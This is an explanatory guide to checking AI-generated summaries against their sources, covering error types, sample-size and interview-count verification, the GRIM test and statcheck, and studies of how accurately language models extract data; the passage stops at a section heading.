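# Checking AI-generated summaries against sample sizes and other source details

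## What can go wrong in an AI-generated summary

An AI-generated summary is a short text in which a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, condenses a longer document or a set of data, called the source. People use these summaries for journal articles, medical records, interview transcripts and news, often because they have no time to read the source. Without reading it, they can't easily notice mistakes.

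A reader can check a summary in a few minutes by comparing a few concrete details, such as the number of participants or interviews, with the source. If the details match, the reader trusts the rest of the summary somewhat more, and if they don't, somewhat less.

The method assumes that the source is clear enough on the chosen details for two people reading the same passage to agree on whether the summary reports them correctly. It also assumes that the accuracy of those details is some evidence of the accuracy of the statements nobody checked. How far either assumption holds depends on how models write summaries and what errors they make.

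### How a language model produces a summary

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, write this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). The earlier tokens include the user's request and the source, if the user supplied it. The probabilities also depend on patterns the model learned in training, so both the supplied text and the training influence every word of the summary.

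The model writes a summary by predicting the next word, with no separate step for looking up and copying figures, although good models reproduce figures correctly most of the time. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, attributes hallucinations (plausible output that is invented or inaccurate) to this process. According to Shao, a web search can reduce hallucinations, but they persist as long as the model works this way.

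A summary depends heavily on how much of the source the model has. With the full text in the prompt, the model can copy every detail the summary needs, but often it has less. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) produced a newsletter of clinical-trial summaries from abstracts alone, because the full papers were typically behind a paywall. Such a summary cannot include a side effect that only the full paper mentions, and any detail that isn't in the abstract came from the model's training or from chance.

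A model that summarizes search results may have even less source material. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), GPT-4o mini had only the results' metadata, the descriptive records that a search engine keeps for each item. Of ten summaries, raters judged five correct, four partially correct and one incorrect. One summary contained "marriage transfers" where the metadata had only "marriage". Others contained guesses about how a result related to the user's query, or left a result out.

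A model can also write what looks like a summary without having a source. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write medical abstracts from titles and cues about journal style, and human reviewers misclassified a substantial fraction of these abstracts. Any sample size in such an abstract is made up, even if it looks ordinary. It therefore helps to find out whether the model had the paper before comparing the summary with it.

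### Four kinds of error

The following study and its summary are invented. The source reads:

> We enrolled 240 adults aged 50 to 70 with chronic back pain at three clinics in one city. We assigned 120 to a walking programme and 120 to usual care. After 12 weeks, pain scores on a 10-point scale had fallen by 1.8 points in the walking group and by 0.9 points in the usual-care group. Fourteen people in the walking group and three in the usual-care group developed knee pain. The programme may reduce back pain over 12 weeks in patients like these.

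The summary reads:

> In a trial of 240 adults with chronic back pain, a 12-week walking programme lowered pain scores by 0.9 points, and 92% of participants completed it. Walking relieves back pain.

| Kind of error | In the summary | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: a detail with no basis in the source | 92% of participants completed the programme | No completion figure |
| Misattribution: a detail that is in the source but belongs to a different group, measure, study or result | Walking lowered pain scores by 0.9 points | 0.9 is the fall under usual care; the walking group's fall was 1.8 |
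| Omission: something important left out | Nothing about knee pain | Fourteen cases against three |
| Overgeneralisation: a conclusion broader than the source's | "Walking relieves back pain" | The programme "may reduce" pain over 12 weeks in patients like these |

The sample size and duration are both correct, so a reader who checked only those would miss all four errors. A reader who searched the source for "0.9" would find it and might stop there. The summary leaves out the knee pain entirely, so a reader will discover it only by starting from the source.

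Real summaries by strong models contain errors of this sort. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave the full text of their own paper, before its release, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They asked each model for an abstract of 100 to 200 words that preserved quantities and added no claims. They checked every claim against the paper and found eight errors, with at least one in each abstract.

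Claude's abstract listed eight linguistic metrics, but the paper has seven, and it named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters. Qwen's abstract gave a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one method of checking facts, but the paper gives only an overall range of 0.04 to 0.13 for four methods. GPT's abstract named Claude instead of GPT as the model that came closest to the human-written summaries. Gemini's abstract reversed a finding about which scores rise when models judge their own work.

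All five abstracts nevertheless correctly reported the main result, that human-written summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness. This counts against the second assumption, because every abstract had a wrong detail alongside the correct conclusion. However, this is only one paper, and its list of errors covers wrong statements but not omissions.

### Checkable details and interpretive claims

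A checkable detail, such as a sample size, a date or a quotation, is a statement that readers can verify from one passage of the source. An interpretive claim is about what the findings mean, how far they apply or which of them matter, and no single passage is enough to verify it.

Summaries can also get details wrong that aren't numbers, and readers can check these against the source too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, the narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the chart listed it as "moderate". Checking the chart quickly reveals the error, which could change the patient's treatment.

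The claim "Walking relieves back pain" is harder to check. A reader can quickly find the paper's cautious sentence, but deciding whether the summary goes too far means considering the participants' age, the trial's length and the improvement under usual care. Whether the knee pain belonged in a two-sentence summary is also a matter of judgement, and careful readers could disagree about it with the same text in front of them.

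Some evidence suggests that models are worse at keeping claims within a study's data than at reporting its numbers, and the first kind of error is harder to check. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise records from a registry of clinical trials. One annotator scored 51 outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). Correct reporting of numerical results averaged 2.29, while avoiding claims that go beyond the trial's data averaged 1.55, the lowest of six dimensions. The gap is large, but it is based on one annotator's scores, and the low-scoring category can include fabricated details as well as inflated conclusions.

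### Faithful and true

A statement in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, even if the source is wrong. Jaaouine and King use a similar distinction, taken from Huang and colleagues, between faithfulness errors, which depart from the supplied text or instructions, and factuality errors, which misrepresent the world. Checking details against the source tests only faithfulness.

A summary can match its source and still be wrong if the source contains an error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an expert assessing GPT-5.2's review of a scientific paper noticed that the main text gave a number as 281, while a supplementary figure showed that the true value was 69281. If a summary repeated 281, checking it against the main text alone would not reveal the error.

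A true statement can still be unfaithful to its source, so a mismatch between the two doesn't always mean the statement is false. The AI company Oumi examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with search results, and found that about nine in ten were accurate but about half contained facts that the cited sources did not support. The Decoder reported that, among the correct answers, the share not fully supported by the linked pages rose from 37% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 56% with Gemini 3.

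Human writers also add details that aren't in the source. Liu and colleagues found that human-written summaries of science papers for lay readers scored below all five models' summaries when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside evidence counted too. They argue that human writers more often add background on purpose, whereas a model's additions are more often fabrications. A reader who finds that a detail is missing from the source therefore still has to check whether it is true.

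### How often summaries contain errors

Automatic detectors flag roughly 3% to 20% of summaries by models in use in 2025 when the models have the full text. Other ways of counting give much lower and much higher figures. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries alone range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries.

Part of the spread comes from the unit researchers count. Williams cites a clinical study by Asgari and colleagues with the same low figure, where it is a rate per sentence. Clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If each sentence has a probability p of containing an error, independently of the others, a summary of k sentences contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.0147 and ten sentences, that is about 14%. In practice errors probably cluster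 in some summaries, which would lower the figure, but a rate per sentence will still be far lower than a rate per summary from the same model.

The software company Vectara measures the percentage of AI-generated summaries that count as hallucinations. Its benchmark gives models the text of more than 7,700 articles to summarize, and a detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. When Vectara launched this version of the benchmark in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. Vectara sells the detector, and the detector's mistakes affect these rates.

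Measured hallucination rates vary with the judge used. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for selected models, as scored by an automatic judge that works from annotated examples. They range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for the older Qwen2.5-72B.

Error rates look lower when individual statements are counted. In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 AI-written statements about the contributions of 50 papers against the papers themselves. They rated 91.7% fully supported and none unsupported. The reported hallucination rate of 0% leaves out statements that were only partly wrong, which were rated "partially supported".

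Zorcic and colleagues checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025 against the abstracts on seven points. Two summaries got the comparison treatment wrong, one got the sample size wrong, and one got the main outcome wrong. The other four points had no errors. With only 30 summaries, one more error on any point would raise its error rate by more than three percentage points.

Liu and colleagues found errors in all five abstracts they checked, a far higher rate than any detector's. They chose a paper dense with technical detail and checked each claim with an author's knowledge of the text. Ordinary readers are more lenient. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared people's verdicts on whole summaries with language models' verdicts on each sentence. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the strict rule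 that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful; results on the other two were mixed. Zhang and colleagues also reviewed by hand 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful. A reader's general impression that a summary is sound is therefore weak evidence about any one sentence in it.

The highest widely quoted figures are for assistants that answer questions about the news and find their own sources, not for summaries of a supplied document. The EBU (2025), the association of European public broadcasters, found with the BBC that 20% of such answers had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information. The 45% headline figure in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* covers answers with any significant issue, and 31% of answers had serious sourcing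 problems.

Most of these counts also exclude omissions. Zorcic and colleagues, for instance, did not count a missing detail as a hallucination. Yet the physicians who assessed chart summaries reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers to questions about cancer research papers. Most of their omissions were minor, but in answers about methods they often left out points such as the sample size.

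## Comparing a reported sample size with the source

The sample size, written n, is the number of people or items a study covered. It is easy to check because most papers give it in the abstract and again in the methods, and comparing two numbers takes no knowledge of the subject. But one study can have several sample sizes, so a number in the summary may appear in the paper and still belong to a different group from the one the summary describes.

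### The several meanings of sample size

In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each participant gets, and the number of people usually falls from stage to stage. Researchers screen people to see who is eligible, enrol those who agree to take part, randomise them to groups (called arms), and analyse those who supplied enough data. Many papers show these numbers in a flow diagram. The following extract is from an invented paper:

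> We screened 412 night-shift nurses with insomnia at two hospitals and enrolled 168 in a two-week run-in, during which they kept a sleep diary. We randomised the 150 who completed it, 76 to light therapy and 74 to usual lighting. After eight weeks, 139 returned the final questionnaire (71 in the light-therapy group and 68 in the usual-lighting group), and we analysed their answers. Insomnia had ended in 32 of the 71 (45%) and 19 of the 68 (28%).

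The abstract of this paper has a misprint, which gives the number analysed as 193 instead of 139.

The run-in began with 168 nurses, the experiment began with 150, and the results describe 139. Each number is a defensible answer to how many nurses took part. The choice matters because people who leave a trial can differ from those who stay. Five nurses in the light-therapy group never returned the questionnaire, so the recovery rate for the whole group was between 42% (32 of 76), if insomnia continued in all five, and 49% (37 of 76), if it ended in all five.

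The unit counted can vary as well as the stage. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (Simmons, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a trial of daily COVID-19 testing in English schools. The control group had 99 schools (102,859 students and 11,798 staff) and the intervention group had 102 schools (111,693 students and 12,229 staff), so the sample size is 201 schools or 238,579 people. Because the researchers randomised schools rather than individuals, "a trial that randomised 238,579 people" would be wrong, even though the sum is right. Studies of diagnostic tests have a similar problem, since one patient may have several lesions and a paper may count patients or lesions.

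People who build software to extract data from papers deal with this by specifying which n they want. *EviStreams* (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets reviewers attach rules to each item, such as "return the analyzed N, not the enrolled N". *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* (Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample instruction to extract the total number recruited at the start, not the number in each arm or the number in the analysis. For the nurses' trial, the first rule gives 139 and the second gives 168. Both are correct, but a summary that contains only "n = 139" or "n = 168" leaves the reader to work out which count it is.

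### The check step by step

The comparison has five steps:

1. Restate the claim with its unit and group. "A study of 150 nurses" is too vague to check, so the reader has to decide whether the sentence is about nurses whom the researchers screened, enrolled, randomised or analysed. The rest of the sentence often settles this. If it reports a result, the relevant n is usually the number analysed.
2. Find the passage or table. A search for the digits is a quick start, but papers also write numbers as words ("Twelve participants") or with a comma ("1,204"). The likely places are the abstract, the methods, the flow diagram, the table of participants' characteristics and the column headings of the results tables.
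3. Decide which n the passage gives. The verb ("enrolled", "randomised", "completed") or the column heading normally shows this.
4. Compare both the number and its description with the restated claim.
5. Record a verdict, with the page or table, so that someone else can repeat the check.

Comparing a reported sample size with the source usually leads to one of five verdicts. The number is a match if both it and its description agree with the source. It is misattributed if it appears in the source but describes a different quantity, such as another group, stage or unit. It is derivable if it isn't in the source but simple arithmetic on the source's numbers produces it. It is absent if it has no basis in the source. The source itself is inconsistent if it gives different numbers for the same quantity in different places.

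The table applies these verdicts to sentences that a summary of the nurses' trial might contain.

| Sentence in the summary | In the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The researchers randomised 150 nurses." | 150 randomised | Match |
| "About 140 nurses completed the trial." | 139 returned the final questionnaire | Match, after rounding |
| "In a study of 412 nurses, light therapy reduced insomnia." | 412 screened; the results cover 139 | Right number for a different quantity |
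| "Of the 76 nurses in the light-therapy group, 45% recovered." | 45% is 32 of the 71 analysed | Right number for a different quantity |
| "Eleven of the randomised nurses did not return the final questionnaire." | 150 − 139 = 11 | Derivable |
| "The sample was 88% female." | No figures on sex | Absent |
| "The researchers analysed 193 nurses." | 193 in the abstract, 139 in the results | Source inconsistent |

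A checker could easily pass the sentence about 412 nurses by mistake. Of those nurses, 244 never enrolled, and the result comes from only about a third of the 412. But a search of the source for "412" finds a match, and "a study of 412 nurses" is a normal way to describe a study that began with that many.

The error in the sentence with 76 and 45% is harder to catch because both numbers are correct for the light-therapy group and appear close together in the paper. The sentence combines them incorrectly, which a reader will notice only by asking what the 45% is a percentage of.

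The missing 88% figure might be in a supplement or on the trial's registry page, so the reader should look there before deciding that the model invented it.

The summary's figure of 193 matches one part of the paper but not another. The reader can tell that 193 is wrong because the two arms add up to 139, and the researchers can't have analysed more nurses than they randomised. A model given only the abstract, as in the newsletter that Zorcic and colleagues produced, could not detect the discrepancy.

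Two errors can get the same verdict even if one matters much more than the other. "The trial enrolled 150 nurses" is wrong because the paper reports that 168 enrolled, but it would mislead few people. "A study of 412 nurses" is also wrong, and it makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The same steps work for checking a number of interviews, where the usual mistake is to confuse the number of interviews with the number of people interviewed.

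### Testing other numbers with a confirmed n

Once the reader has confirmed n, it can help to check the summary's other numbers. The sizes of the trial's arms should add up to the total, and a percentage of n people should correspond to a whole number. In the nurses' trial, 45% of 71 is 31.95, which is close enough to 32. A summary might also give 37% as the share of nurses whose insomnia ended. That figure isn't in the paper, but the reader can derive it, because 32 + 19 = 51 and 51 of 139 is 36.7%.

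The GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, makes this kind of reasoning exact. It applies to averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7. The sum of whole numbers is a whole number, so the average of n answers must be some integer k divided by n. Suppose a text gives the mean as m, printed to d decimals. The mean is possible only if some integer k satisfies

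|k/n − m| ≤ 0.5 · 10⁻ᵈ

The right-hand side is the largest error that rounding can cause. For two decimals, it is 0.005.

The reader multiplies the reported mean by the sample size, takes the whole numbers on either side of the result and divides each by the sample size. For example, if 28 people each gave one whole-number rating and the reported mean is 5.19, the product is 145.32, so the candidate totals are 145 and 146. Dividing these by 28 gives 5.18 and 5.21, to two decimals. No set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 5.19, so the mean, the sample size or the description of the data must be wrong.

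The same condition applies to percentages, because a percentage is the mean of answers coded as 0 or 1. For "37% of 12 interviewees", m = 0.37, d = 2 and n = 12. The product of m and n is 4.44, so the closest possible counts are 4 and 5. Four of 12 is 33% and five is 42%, so 37% is impossible.

The test loses power as n grows, because possible means are 1/n apart while each value printed to two decimals covers a range 0.01 wide. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 two-decimal values from one whole number up to the next can occur, so a wrong value chosen at random would fail the test about 72% of the time. With 71 answers, it would fail about 29% of the time. From n = 100 upwards, possible means are at most 0.01 apart, so every printed value is within rounding distance of a possible mean and none fails.

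Whole percentages have the same limit, since 37% is 0.37. A percentage with one decimal place counts as three decimals, which keeps the test useful up to about n = 1,000. In the nurses' trial, the false statement that 45% of 76 nurses recovered passes the test, because 34 of 76 is 44.7%. If the summary had given the more precise figure of 45.1%, which is correct for 32 of 71, the test would have exposed the wrong denominator, because 34 of 76 rounds to 44.7% and 35 of 76 to 46.1%.

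Missing answers can cause false alarms. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the mean comes from 27 answers, and 140/27 is 5.185, which rounds to 5.19. The "impossible" mean would then be correct, and only the sample size for that question would be slightly off. Papers often give one sample size at the top of a table and don't mention that a few people left individual items blank. Missing answers don't explain the 37% for the 12 interviewees as easily. That figure is possible only if four of them gave no answer, since three of eight is 37.5%, which a writer might round down.

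A reader can also go wrong by using the number of people as n when a scale has several questions. If each of the 28 people answered three questions and the researchers averaged all the answers, n in the formula is 84. 436/84 rounds to 5.19, so that mean is possible. The test doesn't apply to measurements that aren't whole numbers, such as weight or reaction time.

*The GRIM Test*, the paper that presents the method, applied it to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 had data suitable for the test. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one inconsistent mean, and 16 contained several. These figures describe published articles, so they don't show how often models get means wrong. But a model may correctly copy an impossible mean from its source, so a reader who finds one in a summary should check the source before attributing the error to the model.

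The program statcheck performs a different check, on whether a statistical result matches its p-value. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. According to LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), the program converts an article to plain text and searches it for results in the standard format of psychology journals. It recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, then flags any difference from the printed value as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the recomputed value changes whether the result is significant.

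This check is connected to sample size through the degrees of freedom, which in the standard t-test comparing two independent groups equal the total number of people minus two. For the 139 nurses, that is 137. If the paper printed t(137) = 2.35, p = .02, the numbers would agree. If it printed p = .20 instead, statcheck would flag a gross inconsistency. If it printed t(148), which corresponds to 150 people, the reader would know the analysis covered everyone randomised rather than the 139 who returned the questionnaire.

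According to the statcheck website, the program needs the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value together, and doesn't detect results in tables. It allows for rounding, since a printed t-value of 2.35 could be anything from 2.345 to 2.354. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) argues that the program is not a valid check on statistical results. Whatever its accuracy, statcheck is more useful for checking the source than the summary, because a summary for general readers usually leaves out at least one of the three numbers the program needs.

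GRIM and statcheck can detect numbers that contradict one another, but consistent numbers can still be false. If a model invented a trial in which 40 of 80 people recovered, a reported recovery rate of 50% would pass every arithmetic test.

### How accurately models extract sample sizes

Most of the evidence on how often models get sample sizes right comes from systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the studies on a question. Reviewers fill in a form for each study, with fields such as the number of participants and the size of the effect. Researchers have given language models the same task and compared their entries with people's. The form specifies each value to find, whereas a model writing a summary selects which numbers to include, so the results indicate how well a model can find a sample size on request. A model that does this well can still attach the wrong sample size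 to a claim in a summary.

In August and September 2024, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues used Elicit, an AI tool for literature research, to extract data from 20 randomised trials, as reported in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (2025). They compared its entries with those on a nursing-knowledge platform, where one trained reviewer fills in the fields and another checks them. For the number of participants, Elicit's entry was equal to the human one in eight trials and more complete in four, so it was at least as good in 60% of the trials. It lacked something important in seven trials and was wrong in one.

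Elicit did worse on treatment effects. In 19 of the 20 trials, its entry partly matched the human entry but left out important data. Bianchi and colleagues caution that a shorter entry isn't necessarily worse, since the tool and the reviewer may have prioritized different information. They also found that Elicit couldn't read figures such as flowcharts, where many trials report how many people reached each stage.

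Kataoka and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o from May 2024 and o3 from April 2025, on five new trials of therapy for insomnia. GPT-4o was correct on 60.4% of numeric items and 68.8% of text items, such as the country or the study design. For o3, the figures were 74.2% and 81.7%. Part of the gap between numbers and text may come from the scoring, because a number had to match exactly, while two people judged whether a text entry had the right meaning. Some reference values weren't in the papers; the human reviewers had obtained them from the trials' authors.

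The prompting method could greatly raise or lower GPT-4o's accuracy. On ten psoriasis trials, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 96.3% when GPT-4o extracted a few items at a time and tried again wherever it had found nothing. On the original collection of insomnia trials, where many fields should have stayed empty, the same method had the lowest accuracy of the four methods tested, at 54.9%. GPT-4o correctly left a field blank less than 3% of the time. A person who keeps asking a chatbot for a sample size that the paper doesn't contain may get a number anyway.

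In much of this early work, models omitted values more often than they reported wrong ones. Wrong values lower precision, the share of extracted values that are correct, while omissions lower recall, the share of the values in the source that the model found. When GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 extracted data from 58 trials, precision was generally high, but recall for statistical results, which included sample sizes, ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. Missing values made up almost 88% of the errors. In one of the other errors, a control group of 17 people was reported as having 32.

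Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, found a similar pattern with models from 2024. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 36 studies on the treatment of sepsis. Depending on the model, 82% to 92% of entries about a study's background were free of error, compared with only 28% to 81% of entries about outcomes. However, a background entry counted as free of error if about 80% of its information was right, whereas an outcome entry had to have the correct numbers. Missing or incorrect data accounted for about 91% of errors, and fabrication was relatively uncommon.

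Oami and colleagues assessed the number of patients randomised and the number in each group as part of the outcomes. They counted an error in either as major because it could change the result of a review. They also counted a value as incorrect if it came from the wrong group or the wrong set of analysed patients, even if the number appeared in the paper.

The difficulty of extracting a field also depends on how much information it covers. Simmons and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3-70B extract the number of participants together with their groups and relevant characteristics. In 21 studies of several designs, the entry was fully accurate in five and acceptable in 14. The system gave the model only selected chunks of each paper, so the selection may have caused some of the errors. When the researchers repeated each extraction ten times, the most frequent answer for a field appeared about seven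 times on average, though some of the variation was only in wording.

Kosuri and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all now old models, on 125 studies from four areas of medicine and dentistry. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect extraction. Across all fields, the scores ranged from 0.741 to 0.898. They varied much more between sets of studies than between models, which differed by at most about 0.05 on any one set.

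A fuller description of what to extract helped in 78% of comparisons. The gain was usually small, with a median of 0.014, but for one form on oral cancer tests, Claude's score fell from 0.724 to 0.247 without the hints, rules and examples. These descriptions drew on pilot papers from the same reviews, so a new review might gain less at first. A person asking for a summary can likewise specify which sample size they want, such as the number analysed in each arm.

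Kosuri and colleagues examined every disagreement between the models and the human reference in 52 studies, chosen partly for their low scores. They attributed 298 disagreements to model errors. In 138 of these, the model had missed a row or value that was in the paper, and in the other 160 it had mixed up arms, time points, cohorts, denominators or treatment schedules. One group of 49 errors included cases where the model gave the sample size of the whole trial instead of the number analysed in one arm, and cases where it gave a value from a neighbouring column.

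When a summary mixes up sample sizes in this way, its number appears in the source but refers to a different quantity, so searching for the digits won't expose the error. For current models, then, determining which sample size the passage gives is at least as important as finding the number. The 49 cases don't give an error rate, because they come from a selection of difficult studies and include only disagreements.

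Other recent results also suggest that AI systems have trouble with papers that report many groups. The abstract of *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports that AI systems working under expert supervision were 98% to 100% accurate but 85% to 98% complete, with lower completeness for studies that had several subgroups or dense data. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a single-pass extraction of subgroup results from a cancer trial called IPSOS. Of 12 rows, eight contained at least one error and two were missing. The same paper notes that stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.8 make fewer errors, at a higher cost. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), which used the newer gpt-6-luna, checks against the source still restored participant counts in a review of human-computer interaction research.

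Elicit has improved since Bianchi and colleagues tested it. It now extracts data from tables and figures, including diagrams, and links each value to its place in the source. In a randomised noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by no more than a set margin, Elicit had a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. The company reports 96% accuracy for data on methods, participants and interventions. A value can be inaccurate without being a hallucination, for example if it belongs to another arm of the study, so the two figures measure different things.

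A very high accuracy figure may reflect easy questions. In one study, o3 extracted data with 100% accuracy. Challener and O'Horo (2026) pointed out in a letter, *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, that the model had only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. The fields, such as theme, time and place, could be filled in from an abstract, and none explicitly asked for quantitative data such as denominators or effect sizes. The result is therefore little evidence of whether o3 would report the right n for a particular finding.

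### When the model and the human record disagree

People make mistakes when they extract data, though studies of extraction usually treat human entries as correct. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) compared human-only extraction with extraction by people using AI, across six systematic reviews and 9,341 data points. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced an entry found incorrect data in 11.0% of the human-only entries and 9.0% of the AI-assisted ones. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.7% and 2.5%.

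While scoring the models, Oami and colleagues found omissions and inaccuracies in their human reference and corrected it against the original publications. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that their human entries may also contain errors, even though a second reviewer had checked them.

A raw count of disagreements can overstate a model's errors. Kosuri and colleagues examined 1,003 disagreements and found that only 30% were model errors. In 27%, the human reference was wrong, blank or mistakenly marked as "not reported". In another 24%, the human reviewers had followed a convention that the paper didn't state, such as converting a dose or reading a value off a graph, while the model had given the literal value. In 11%, the field could reasonably be read in two ways, and in 6%, the entries differed only in form. A language model proposed these labels, and an expert in systematic reviews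 verified each one.

A similar problem arises when someone checks an AI-generated summary against another summary, a database entry or a colleague's notes. If the summary of the nurses' trial gives n = 150 and the database gives n = 139, both may be correct. The reader has to return to the paper to see which nurses each number includes and which number fits the sentence. Even the paper isn't always enough. In 22 of Kosuri and colleagues' 1,003 cases, the reviewer couldn't tell from the paper's text whether the model was at fault.

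## Checking interview counts, theme counts and quotations

A summary of interview research usually gives the number of interviews, some indication of how many people expressed each idea, and a few quotations. A reader can check all three, but often needs the transcripts as well as the published paper.

### What there is to count

Researchers who analyse interviews mark passages of the transcripts with codes, short labels such as "staff shortages". They group related codes into themes, the broader ideas that the paper reports. A codebook lists the codes and, ideally, defines them. This work produces several counts, and "n = 25" could refer to more than one of them, just as a trial's sample size could be the number of people enrolled or the number analysed.

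| Count | Record that settles it |
|---|---|
| People interviewed | The methods section or a list of participants |
| Transcripts available | The files in the archive or folder |
| Transcripts analysed | The methods section, including any exclusions |
| Participants per theme (the theme count) | A table of which codes apply to which participants |
| Mentions of a theme | The coded passages, with the rule for separating one mention from the next |

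Counts of coded extracts are easy to mistake for counts of people. *RAELM* (2026) presents a methodology for designing software and evaluates it through interviews. The 14 transcripts yielded 1,976 coded extracts, of which 1,057 were evaluative, and 45% of those were endorsements of the methodology. A summary could turn this into "45% of interviewees endorsed the methodology". The percentage arithmetic used earlier shows that this is wrong, because six of 14 people is 43% and seven is 50%. One talkative supporter can supply dozens of favourable extracts, so the share of extracts is poor evidence of the share of people.

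The best record for a theme count is a participant-by-code matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each code. Adding up a column gives the number of participants with that code. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring* (2026) used such a matrix, and a second researcher rechecked the quotations and participant counts against the transcripts. A language model had proposed some of the initial codes, but people made all the later decisions. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026) counted theme frequencies by hand and used none from a model.

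Most readers of a summary don't have a matrix, and the paper may not contain theme counts at all. For *Examining Increased Ritalin and Adderall Use Among Low-Income People Who Use Drugs* (2026), Aronson, Quiles and colleagues interviewed 16 people and described their answers with phrases such as "many participants" and "almost all". If a summary said that 12 of the 16 used Adderall to avoid heavy sedation, the number would have no basis in the article, and only the transcripts could confirm it. The article also reports questionnaire results from 102 other people, and a summary could wrongly give 102 as the number of people interviewed.

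### A worked example: the Mannheimer interviews

Sara Mannheimer interviewed researchers and data curators for a dissertation on how people share and reuse research data. Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues used her transcripts to test QualAnalyzer, a browser extension, in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026). The extension gives a language model one transcript at a time and saves each prompt and output, so a researcher can later see what the model based its answer on.

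Of the 30 participants, 28 agreed to share their transcripts, and the public dataset contained 25. Lu and colleagues excluded three transcripts with missing data and report that they analysed 23. The correct number of interviews in a summary is therefore 30 for the dissertation, 25 for the public dataset and 23 for the QualAnalyzer test.

However, 25 less 3 is 22, so the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another result supports 23 as the number analysed. The model, GPT-5.2, coded every transcript twice and found the same number of mentions both times in 83% to 87% of transcripts. Those percentages match 19 and 20 transcripts out of 23. With 22 transcripts, the closest possible values are 82% and 86%. This doesn't explain the discrepancy, but readers can check the 25 by counting the files in the public dataset.

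Lu and colleagues had the model look for three codes from Mannheimer's codebook. For each transcript, the model recorded whether each code was present, how many times the participant mentioned it, and the supporting passages.

| Code | Transcripts with the code: model (of 23) | Transcripts with the code: codebook (of 30) | Mentions: model | Mentions: codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and metadata | 10 | 9 | 17–19 | 11 |
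| IRB | 21 | 22 | 43–44 | 33 |
| Consent language and procedures | 15 | 15 | 40–41 | 28 |

The numbers of transcripts nearly match, but the model found at least 30% more mentions than the codebook for every code, even though it had seven fewer transcripts. The excess wasn't random variation between runs, because the two passes agreed perfectly on whether a code was present and their mention counts never differed by more than one. Lu and colleagues don't explain the excess. Because QualAnalyzer saved the passage behind each mention, a researcher could check which of the additional ones are genuine.

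Even the close match on presence is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the totals cover different sets of interviews. Both totals for the consent code are 15, but up to seven of the codebook's 15 could be among the seven interviews that the model never had. If all seven were, the model would have found the code in seven transcripts where Mannheimer had not. Only a transcript-by-transcript comparison would show whether the model and Mannheimer agree.

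### Why "present" is easier to verify than "how often"

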